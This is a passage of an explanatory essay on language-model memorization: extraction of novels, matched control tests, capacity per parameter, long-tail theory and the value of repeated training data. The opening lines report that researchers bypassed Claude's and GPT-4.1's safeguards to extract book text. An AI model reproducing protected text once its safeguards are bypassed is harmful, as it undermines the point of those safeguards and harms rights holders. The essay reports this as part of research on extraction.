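Gemini and Grok did this on request. Claude and GPT-4.1 did it only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank them.

The 2025 novel served as a check, and no model could continue even its opening. This result and the length of the matches make it very hard to argue that the models were writing plausible prose that happened to match the originals. All four models also failed to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, one of the older books, so a book's age alone doesn't make it extractable.

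Ahmed and colleagues caution that their results are a poor guide to the average book, let alone the average web page. They mostly picked books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized by another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and even so, most runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less. Very famous books probably also have many copies and long quotations in the training data, which fits the 2023 finding about duplication. However, the figures are loose lower bounds on how much text can be extracted. When the researchers tried GPT-4.1 again chapter by chapter, they recovered more.

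### Comparing seen and unseen text

When a model reproduces thousands of words of a novel, there is little doubt that it memorized them, but many claims about memorization rest on much shorter matches. For these, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that researchers should always test similar unseen text alongside the training text. One of their examples is the loophole from 2021. They asked an OLMo 2 model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It repeated 70.1 percent of the training passages and 70.6 percent of the unseen ones. Without the result for unseen passages, 70 percent could look like an impressive extraction rate.

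The Gretzky line is a less obvious example. A method from 2024 treats a text as memorized if a search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. With a slightly relaxed success condition, the search succeeded for the Gretzky line on Llama 2 13B. But it also succeeded for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model was trained. Llama may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't establish that.

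The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose goes as follows:

1. Choose the training passages to test.
2. Choose control passages that the model hasn't seen but that otherwise resemble the training passages in source, format and length.
3. Score every passage in the same way, for example by the probability of its suffix given its prefix.
4. Decide in advance how often it is acceptable to call an unseen passage memorized.
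5. Use the control scores to set a threshold that unseen passages will exceed no more often than that.
6. Claim that a training passage is memorized only if it scores above the threshold.

The threshold comes from a conformal test, a statistical method that uses only the ranks of the scores. With $N$ control passages $W_1,\dots,W_N$, a tested passage $s$ gets the p-value

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}.$$

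Suppose a training passage scores higher than all 19 controls. Its p-value is 1/20, or 5 percent. An unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls would be equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it would rank first one time in 20, whatever the distribution of the scores. If one control had scored at least as high as the training passage, the p-value would have been 2/20, and a researcher using a 5 percent limit could not have claimed memorization.

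With 19 controls, the limit can't be stricter than 5 percent, so Cooper and colleagues used many more. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data, using 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as controls. With a limit of 0.1 percent, a training passage passes only if it scores above the fifth-highest control. At most four controls then score at least as high as the passage, and 5/5,001 is just under 0.1 percent.

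This threshold was a probability of 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes and 0.95 for 10-token suffixes. The 10-token threshold was much higher because unseen suffixes of that length are often so easy to predict that only near-certainty suggests memorization.

The standard yes-or-no test makes no such correction, so it produces false positives. OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54 percent of the training passages with exactly the right 10 tokens, but it also did so for 1.84 percent of unseen passages. This suggests that about 24 percent of the apparent extractions (1.84 divided by 7.54), or about 92 of 377 passages, are false positives, though the comparison can't identify which ones. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The 0.04 percent came from a single supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to contain older text from the training data.

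A longer suffix therefore gives fewer matches but better evidence. With probability scores and the 0.1 percent limit, the share of passages memorized was 2.64 percent for 50-token suffixes and 1.06 percent for 10-token suffixes, after subtracting the expected false positives.

The same correction helps with the puzzle about model size. Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of three OLMo 2 models to account for larger models' greater skill at guessing unseen text. With a limit of 1 percent, the memorized share still rose from 7.62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 9.08 percent at 13 billion and 11.38 percent at 32 billion. But with a limit of 0.1 percent, the share was 3.7 percent for both of the larger models. The 2023 finding that larger models memorize more seems to hold, but the evidence is weaker at the strictest settings.

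The guarantee depends on the controls. If Wikipedia entries from 2024 were harder to predict than older ones for reasons unrelated to memory, the threshold would be too low. Controls that copy older text push it too high. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such copies among their 5,000 controls. At the strictest possible limit, 0.02 percent, removing them raised the memorized share from 0.44 to 3.06 percent.

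Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that extraction doesn't necessarily show memorization, because models may complete text verbatim that they weren't explicitly trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen text in that work could include near-copies of training passages, such as lines from the US Constitution, and that completing those is memorization in any useful sense. The dispute is partly about how to define memorization, since a model that pieces a passage together from many near-copies has learned it from training data either way. But it also shows how hard it is to find text that a model trained on much of the web has never seen.

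### Memorized passages that never appear

Cooper and colleagues also made matched comparisons for individual books. They took four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with one that the same author published after that data ended. They scored every overlapping 50-token stretch and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book, after excluding passages it quotes from older works. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".

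| Book | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | $10^{-24}$ | almost none | almost none |

Even a probability as low as $10^{-27}$ can be evidence of memorization, because it is a product of 50 probabilities. A suffix reaches $10^{-27}$ if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 0.29, and $10^{-21}$ if it gives each about 0.38. The model apparently can't predict fifty tokens in a row that well in unseen prose by the same author. These thresholds lack the statistical guarantee of the Wikipedia test, since each is just the highest score in one other book. But the method found almost no memorization in *Killer Instinct*, which suggests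 that it doesn't find memorization in every old book.

Much of this text would never appear in practice. If a suffix has probability $p$, it takes about $3/p$ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once. For $p = 10^{-21}$, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, random sampling would recover only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, although 68.5 percent of it counts as memorized. A more systematic search through likely continuations recovered another 1.8 percent. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the term "extractable memorization" for passages that meet the threshold and that someone could realistically get the model to produce.

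Matched comparisons limit how often researchers wrongly claim memorization, but they put no upper limit on how much a model has memorized. A passage that scores below the threshold may still be stored in the parameters in a form the prompt doesn't bring out. Estimating the total requires a different measure, such as bits stored per parameter.

Extraction also measures only wording. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered no passage long enough to count, so the book's extraction score was zero. Yet the model wrote its own version of the opening, in which Ser Waymar faces the Others alone in the snow while Will watches, so it had plainly learned the scene. Researchers have also extracted alignment training data from open models, but recovering an example doesn't show whether the model's behaviour depends on that example or on something more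 general learned from many.

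## How much a model can memorize, and when memorizing helps

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a model memorizes in total by treating the model as a tool for compressing text.

Any program that assigns probabilities to text can also compress it. A standard coding method turns a text with probability $p$ into about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the model's loss added up over all the tokens and measured in bits. Suppose a passage takes 150 bits to encode with the help of a good general model of English, and only 40 with the help of the model under study. The second model then holds about 110 bits of information about that particular passage. As a formula,

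$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \log_2 \max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $p$ comes from the model under study and $p_{\text{ref}}$ from a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. The score is zero if the model predicts the passage no better than the reference does. Morris and colleagues call this quantity unintended memorization. One of their examples is the question "What is $2^{100}$?" followed by its 31-digit answer. A reference model that can do arithmetic also finds the answer probable, so it counts as generalization.

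### Bits per parameter

With real text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this by first training models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits ($2^{11} = 2{,}048$), so a string carries 704 bits. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by storing it.

Researchers trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sets of strings of different sizes. The number of bits a model stored rose with the size of the set and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the extra precision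 added little capacity.

The project trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. It used the two largest sizes for a different test, which measured whether you can tell from the loss on a passage that the passage was in the training data. A formula based on the ratio of capacity to dataset size predicted the test's scores within about 3 points in four of six cases, and missed by 4 and 9 points in the other two. This is some indirect evidence that capacity keeps growing with model size.

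Other studies report lower figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, had very small models memorize random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger sets. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found 0.785 bits per parameter for small models that memorized random labels. The number depends on the data, the architecture and the training.

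Basareh and colleagues also question whether a model's capacity grows in proportion to its size. They argue that earlier studies tuned their training too little, and they find that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their set-up also adds a row to a table of parameters for every new person or place, and with 49,920 facts, the largest number they tested, that table holds 99 percent of all parameters. When all parameters are counted, the bits stored per parameter seem to level off, which is compatible with capacity growing in proportion to size.

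### When the memory is full

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text from which they had removed duplicates. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its loss on held-out text rose. Once the text exceeded capacity, that loss fell quickly. This pattern is called double descent, where performance on new cases gets worse around the point at which a model can only just fit its training data, then improves beyond it. One explanation they mention is that a model without room for each example has to share information between examples, and the information they share is mostly general.

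Past that point, the measured memorization of individual examples fell. Part of the fall may come from how memorization was measured. The reference was the best-predicting model available, often a larger one, so a small model scores zero on every passage that it predicts worse than the reference does, whether or not it has forgotten anything. In an appendix, Morris and colleagues describe total memorization as roughly constant and split among more examples, so that each example gets less.

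According to the 2025 abstract, "grokking" begins when capacity fills. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the word. This is probably an improvement, because grokking usually means that a model training on a fixed dataset gets its training examples right long before it gets new ones right.

Song and Ye tested whether capacity predicts grokking. They trained small models on half of all the division problems in an arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, like the hours on a clock. Having enough capacity to memorize the training half didn't guarantee grokking, since many models with more than enough learned the rule without delay. A better predictor was how long a model took to learn the rule compared with how long it took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Larger models memorize faster, so they tended to finish memorizing before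 they learned the rule, which produced the delay.

Larger primes mean more training problems for the same rule. Song and Ye predicted from their fits that no model size would grok consistently above a prime of about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. These are toy problems with one exact rule, but they show that a model with enough examples of the same rule can generalize without first running out of memory.

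### An average passage in a large model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Divided evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.017 bits per token. For other models, the bits per token can be calculated by dividing 3.6 by the number of training tokens per parameter.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Bits per token | Bits per 50-token passage |
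|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 | 0.18 | 9 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 214 | 0.017 | 0.84 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 0.0019 | 0.10 |
| Smallest K2-Horizon model | 5,800 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

The Chinchilla law's estimate of a perfect predictor's loss is 1.69, or about 2.4 bits per token. Even a model with perfect general knowledge would therefore need about 120 bits to store an average 50-token passage exactly. The second model in the table has less than 1 bit of memory for each such passage in its training text. If it used all its memory for exact storage, it could keep about 100 billion tokens, or 0.7 percent of that text.

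The experiments on web text match this arithmetic. When the deduplicated training set was large enough, models completed passages from it barely more often than passages they had never seen.

These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The second model is 3,500 times larger than any model whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured. Their models also trained on most strings hundreds or thousands of times, while a large model trains on much of its text only once or a few times. According to Basareh and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude below the parameter count, because structured knowledge uses most of the capacity. So 0.017 bits per token is probably too high.

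This limits one version of the worry about coverage. A model that has read about millions of difficult customers can't have stored them all individually, so its skill with an ordinary complaint must rest largely on patterns that many complaints share. Such patterns can still be narrow, like "apologize, then offer a refund", which fits thousands of exchanges and takes almost no memory.

### Why some passages get far more than their share

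Splitting a model's capacity evenly across its training data gives only an average, and the model can use more of it on some texts than on others. A novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 240,000 bits at 2.4 bits per token, roughly a millionth of what the 70-billion-parameter model can hold. The model has plenty of room for *Harry Potter*, so capacity doesn't explain why a model memorizes that book and not another.

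Repetition is the best-established reason that models memorize text. Extraction studies have repeatedly found that models memorize duplicated text more often. Repetition also seems to help with facts, since *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses model size and topic frequency together to predict how well models recall them.

Larger models learn more partly because they retain more between encounters with a task. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained simple networks on a mix of common tasks and one rare task, which they withheld for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of the rare task each time it appeared, then forgot it as training on the common tasks resumed, while wider networks kept what they had learned and added to it. The researchers also inserted invented tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million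 to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

Rarity can also make a passage more likely to be memorized. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on web text with no duplicates, and it still memorized some passages far more than others. These tended to contain unusual words, and 17 of the 20 most memorized included text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. A plausible reason is that in mostly English data, few other passages train the model to predict something different after that token. General knowledge also predicts unusual passages badly, so storing them saves more bits.

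Compressibility also matters, though it's less clear how. In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave open models 100 tokens of training text and counted how many single-token edits separated the model's next 50 tokens from the original. They pooled all passages with the same number of edits and measured each pool's entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to encode a token given only how often each token occurs in the pool. For OLMo 2 7B, entropy rose almost linearly, from about 4 bits where the model reproduced the text exactly to about 11 where it got nothing right, with a correlation of 0.945. The relationship was much weaker for individual passages.

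Much of this correlation must come from simple text being easier to guess, because it was just as strong, 0.965, on test questions the model had never seen. It therefore doesn't show that models memorize simple text best. Part of it may also be a statistical artifact, because few passages were reproduced exactly, and a small pool tends to contain fewer different tokens. When the researchers compressed the pools with an ordinary compression program instead, the correlation was only −0.26.

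The findings on rare words and simple text are compatible because the first concerns how many bits a model stores and the second concerns which text it can reproduce exactly. A licence notice takes few bits to store, so a model can easily reproduce it exactly. A strange Japanese sentence takes many bits, so it adds more to the measured total if the model stores it.

### Why good learning may require memorization

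So far, memorization looks like something a model does with spare room. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it can be necessary for generalizing well. His setting is classification, where a learner gets labelled examples and has to label new ones. Each class contains many distinct kinds. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common, while a very large number are rare but together make up much of the data. This is a long-tailed distribution. The argument goes like this:

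1. In a dataset of $n$ examples from a long-tailed distribution, many kinds appear exactly once.
2. The learner often can't work out the label of such a one-off from the other examples, so to get it right it has to memorize it.
3. Some one-offs belong to kinds with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are likely enough to come up again that remembering them pays. Others are flukes that will almost never recur.
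4. After a single example, the learner can't tell which is which.
5. A learner that wants the best possible accuracy therefore has to memorize both, including some that turn out to be useless.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the training examples are then one-offs, meaning the only examples of their kind. Each one-off the learner gets wrong adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, guessing gets a tenth of them right, so ignoring one-offs adds about $0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47 \approx 7$ percentage points of error. This is large compared with the best possible learner's error of about 15 percent.

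Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They gave each training image a counterfactual memorization score, which is how much more often models labelled the image correctly when they had trained on it than when they had not. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 percent of the training images. About 32 percent of the images scored 0.3 or more. Many of these showed odd views or were mislabelled. Even so, removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6 points.

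That difference is modest, and removing a third of any dataset would do some harm. More tellingly, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, about 3 percent of the test set, whose correct labelling depended noticeably on particular memorized training images. For 1,298 of them, it depended on just one training image, usually one that looked very similar. As the theory predicts, memorization mattered much less on a collection of handwritten digits, which has much less variety.

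It's uncertain how far this carries over to language models. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear whether the theory's assumptions hold for typical datasets. A language model predicts text instead of choosing among a few labels, and it has usually learned a great deal that bears on a new case.

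The argument seems hard to refute for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no rule can predict. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for a simplified world in which true claims are a tiny, random fraction of all plausible ones. If a model retains at most $R$ bits per fact and still accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction $2^{-R}$ of the false ones. With 5 bits per fact, that is one false claim in 32, and with 10 bits, about one in 1,000. They also show that learning rules and memorizing facts compete for the same limited memory.

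*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization can also be useful because a model can combine rare examples it memorized separately. For instance, a model that has memorized one article about a rare disease and another about a rare drug interaction might be able to advise a patient affected by both, even if no text mentions the combination.

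### What more data does to the tail

More data turns some one-offs into repeated cases. In Feldman's example, the learner should expect to see the 4,400th most common kind about once. With ten times the data, it should expect to see that kind about ten times and the 44,000th most common kind about once. Whether one-offs run out depends on whether the number of kinds is limited. The table compares a fixed list of 50,000 kinds with a list that grows as fast as the dataset, using Zipf's law for both.

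| Training examples | One-offs, with 50,000 kinds | One-offs, with as many kinds as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 17% (8,500) | 17% (8,500) |
| 500,000 | 2.4% (12,000) | 15% (77,000) |
| 5 million | almost none (about 7) | 14% (700,000) |

If the list is fixed, a large enough dataset has almost no one-offs. If the list keeps growing, the share of one-offs hardly falls as the dataset gets larger, so their number rises sharply. The grammar of a language is probably closer to the fixed list, while names, events and private correspondence are closer to the growing one. As far as I know, nobody has worked out which list better describes the situations that call for moral judgement.

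The table also assumes that a model can store whatever the data makes useful to store. Adding data in the same proportions makes rare topics appear more often, but common topics also appear more often and still compete for the same parameters. This is why Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues expect a small model to miss some rare tasks even with unlimited data. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) report in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training data contains more facts than a model has room for, the model recalls fewer of them than its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear much more often than others. They remedy this by training on a selection of the data that contains fewer facts.

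With a larger dataset, a model of a given size can memorize less of the average example, but it can still memorize much of what is repeated or unusual. It may have memorized, almost word for word, a dilemma that thousands of websites discuss, along with the approved answer, even if it remembers almost nothing of an ordinary conversation on the same subject. If a researcher tests the model's values with the famous version of the dilemma, a good answer may show only that the model remembers the approved one.

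## What repeated data is worth

A child may hear the same bedtime story a hundred times, while a model in pretraining reads far more text but sees most of it only once or a few times. If a model learned as much from the hundredth pass as from the first, developers could train on far less text and repeat it, so huge training sets would be convenient but not necessary. If repetition soon stops helping, models need variety in a way that people apparently don't.

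The question is also becoming practical. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while pretraining computation grows fourfold each year. Over five years at those rates, computation would grow about a thousandfold and text by 16 percent. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine among the areas where data is scarcest.

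### Early results that seemed to conflict

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. For a fixed training budget, they found that up to four epochs of repeated data were almost as good as the same number of fresh tokens. Further epochs added less and less. They adapted the Chinchilla law to this by replacing the number of training tokens with an "effective" number,

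$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^*}\right)\right],$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ the number of epochs and $R^*$ a fitted constant. The first few repeats count almost fully, but the total can never exceed $U(1+R^*)$. If $R^*$ were 10, even a thousand epochs would be worth less than eleven times the original data. In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful.

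A year earlier, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* that repeating a small part of the data while keeping the rest unique clearly harmed performance. When 0.1 percent of the data appeared 100 times, making up about a tenth of training, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as one with 400 million. Its ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt suffered most.

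The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found the same peak when they replayed a tenth of the training tokens up to 20,000 times. A plausible reason is that memorizing a mid-sized subset can use up much of the model's capacity, while a tiny subset takes little capacity to memorize and a large one isn't repeated often enough to be memorized.

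### The value and the cost of a repeated token

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) shows that much of the conflict comes from using different baselines. A developer who has run out of text needs to know whether another epoch is better than stopping, so the right baseline is one epoch on the same text. Measuring how much worse repetition is than having more text requires a different baseline, a model trained for equally long on fresh text.

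The first baseline gives the value of a repeated token. Suppose a model trains for $R$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens, or $D = RU$ tokens in total. Let $U_{\text{eq}}$ be the number of fresh tokens that would give the same held-out loss in a single epoch. The value is then

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}.$$

A value of 1 means repeated tokens were as good as new ones, 0 means they added nothing, and a negative value means they did harm. For example, a model with 59 million parameters trained twice on the same 25 billion tokens and reached the loss expected from 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second epoch was equivalent to 21.2 billion fresh tokens, and dividing that by the 25 billion repeated tokens gives a value of 0.85.

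That estimate is imprecise, because even fresh data hardly improves such a small model by then. A change of 0.002 bits per byte in the measured loss could move the estimate to anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. Bits per byte is the loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes (about one per letter in English), so it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

The main experiment covered five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every budget. Over eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token fell to zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter, but only to about 0.65 at 300.

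The second baseline gives the excess loss, meaning how much worse a model does than one trained for equally long on fresh text. In bits per byte, Chai and Xiong found

$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The quantity $z$ is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Since the exponent is close to 1, doubling $z$ slightly more than doubles the cost.

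They also define a critical epoch count, $R_c$, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}.$$

This is four to five epochs for budgets of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. The number rises because the benefit of fresh data shrinks as the budget grows, and the penalty for repeating data shrinks even faster.

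Consider a model with 300 million parameters and 6 billion unique tokens. (The formula for $z$ counts all parameters and the one for $R_c$ leaves out the table that represents the vocabulary, but this example uses 300 million for both.)

| | 4 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens, $D$ | 24 billion | 72 billion |
| $z$ | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Excess loss, bits per byte | 0.003 | 0.011 |
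| Training tokens per parameter, $D/N$ | 80 | 240 |
| Critical epoch count, $R_c$ | 7.7 | 10 |

The 4-epoch run is well below its critical count, and the 12-epoch run is above its own. The critical count rises with the number of epochs, because more epochs mean more training per parameter. For this model, the number of epochs reaches the critical count at about 9.5. Training past that point doesn't necessarily make the model worse, and the harm from repetition is small even at 12 epochs. For comparison, a model with 252 million parameters improved by 0.088 bits per byte when its data grew from 1 billion to 4 billion fresh tokens.

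The formula also accounts for the earlier results. Four epochs at about 20 training tokens per parameter, close to what Muennighoff and colleagues tested, give a $z$ of 0.6 and raise the loss by about 0.01 bits per byte, an increase that is easy to overlook. The small subset that Hernandez and colleagues repeated has very few unique tokens per parameter, so its $z$ is very large.

Repetition can also do harm. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss. A formula based on effective data can't represent such an increase.

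### Why larger models tolerate fewer epochs

When the amount of unique text is fixed, $z$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. The three smallest, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear harm even after 64 epochs. For the five larger models, the best number of epochs fell steadily as size increased.

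| Parameters | Epochs at the lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

The capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter suggests a reason. A model with 2 billion parameters would have room for about 7 bits per token of this text, probably enough to store nearly all of it, while one with 127 million would have less than half a bit per token. The larger model can keep lowering its training loss by memorizing, but the smaller one has to rely on patterns that many passages share. In a related experiment, the larger models' training loss kept falling under heavy repetition while their held-out loss rose, as this explanation would predict.

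This doesn't mean that large models are inherently bad at learning from repeated text. When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code it was lower, falling from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew, perhaps because code is more predictable and models learn less from another pass.

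The order of the repeats matters too, as it does for people, who remember more when they space out their revision. Going through the whole dataset several times worked much better than repeating each chunk several times in a row, which raised the loss on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repeating chunks in a row also nearly eliminated the gap between the model's loss on seen and unseen text, so a small gap is weak evidence that a model generalizes well.

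The exact constants may not apply to commercial models. The largest model in these experiments had 2 billion parameters, and none was trained with weight decay, a common way to limit memorization.

### How far a fixed dataset can stretch

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training, so a model tends to lose details that the data doesn't keep reinforcing. It is one form of regularization, a set of methods that help keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

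Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured its effect by adding a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla law. The simplest version of the penalty is

$$P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where $P$ is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens still count as training data, but they also add to the loss through overfitting, meaning that the model fits its training text at the expense of new text. Increasing weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70 percent. The stronger setting made models slightly worse when they saw their data only once, so it pays off only when there is enough repetition.

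The researchers also tested their law by training models of the sizes it predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the original Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, while a fuller version of the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 for the smaller one. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. So once a dataset has been repeated a few times, using extra computation on a larger model can be better than training for more epochs.

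Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team took from another team's training runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted those constants to the Muennighoff team's own single-epoch runs, the two analyses agreed.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed dataset with no limit on computation. Their main dataset had 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate of what a person takes in while growing up. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, performance kept improving as models got larger.

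They then added ensembling, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random settings and is trained on the data in a different order, so it may learn different patterns. The ordinary recipe already included repetition, and the table shows how many times as much data it would need to match each method.

| Method | Best models actually trained | Estimate for unlimited size |
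|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, while 3.75 comes from five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Most of the benefit remains when only one model is run afterwards. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight such models, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

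These results suggest that models need so much data partly because developers chose their training methods when text was plentiful. But with a fivefold gain in data efficiency, 200 million tokens would be worth about a billion, still thousands of times less than a frontier model's training set. Kim and colleagues expect a similar gain on larger datasets, but the largest they tested had 1.6 billion tokens.

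### Repetition in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, repetition can have the opposite effect. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on worked solutions in which another model reasons at length before answering. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied the number of different examples. The table shows the results for Olmo 3 7B, averaged over two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test.

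| Epochs | Different examples | Average score | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% |

The model trained for 128 epochs on 400 examples scored more than twice as high as the one trained for a single epoch on 51,200. Scores stopped improving at about the point where the model had memorized its training examples. But too much repetition hurt the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, whose average score peaked at 29.1 percent after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4 percent after 128.

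Much of the gain came from learning to finish answers. On the science test, the model trained for one epoch completed only 31 percent of its answers before reaching the length limit, and 43 percent of those were correct. The model trained for 16 epochs on 3,200 examples completed 99 percent, and 41 percent of those were correct. These figures don't show that repetition taught the model much science, though its reasoning may have improved, since the questions that the one-epoch model finished were probably easier than average.

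Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. With 16 epochs and a smaller budget, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0 percent on one of the mathematics competitions, compared with 37.3 percent for the model trained on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open, but this result supports one interpretation they offer, that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

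### Why the two stages differ

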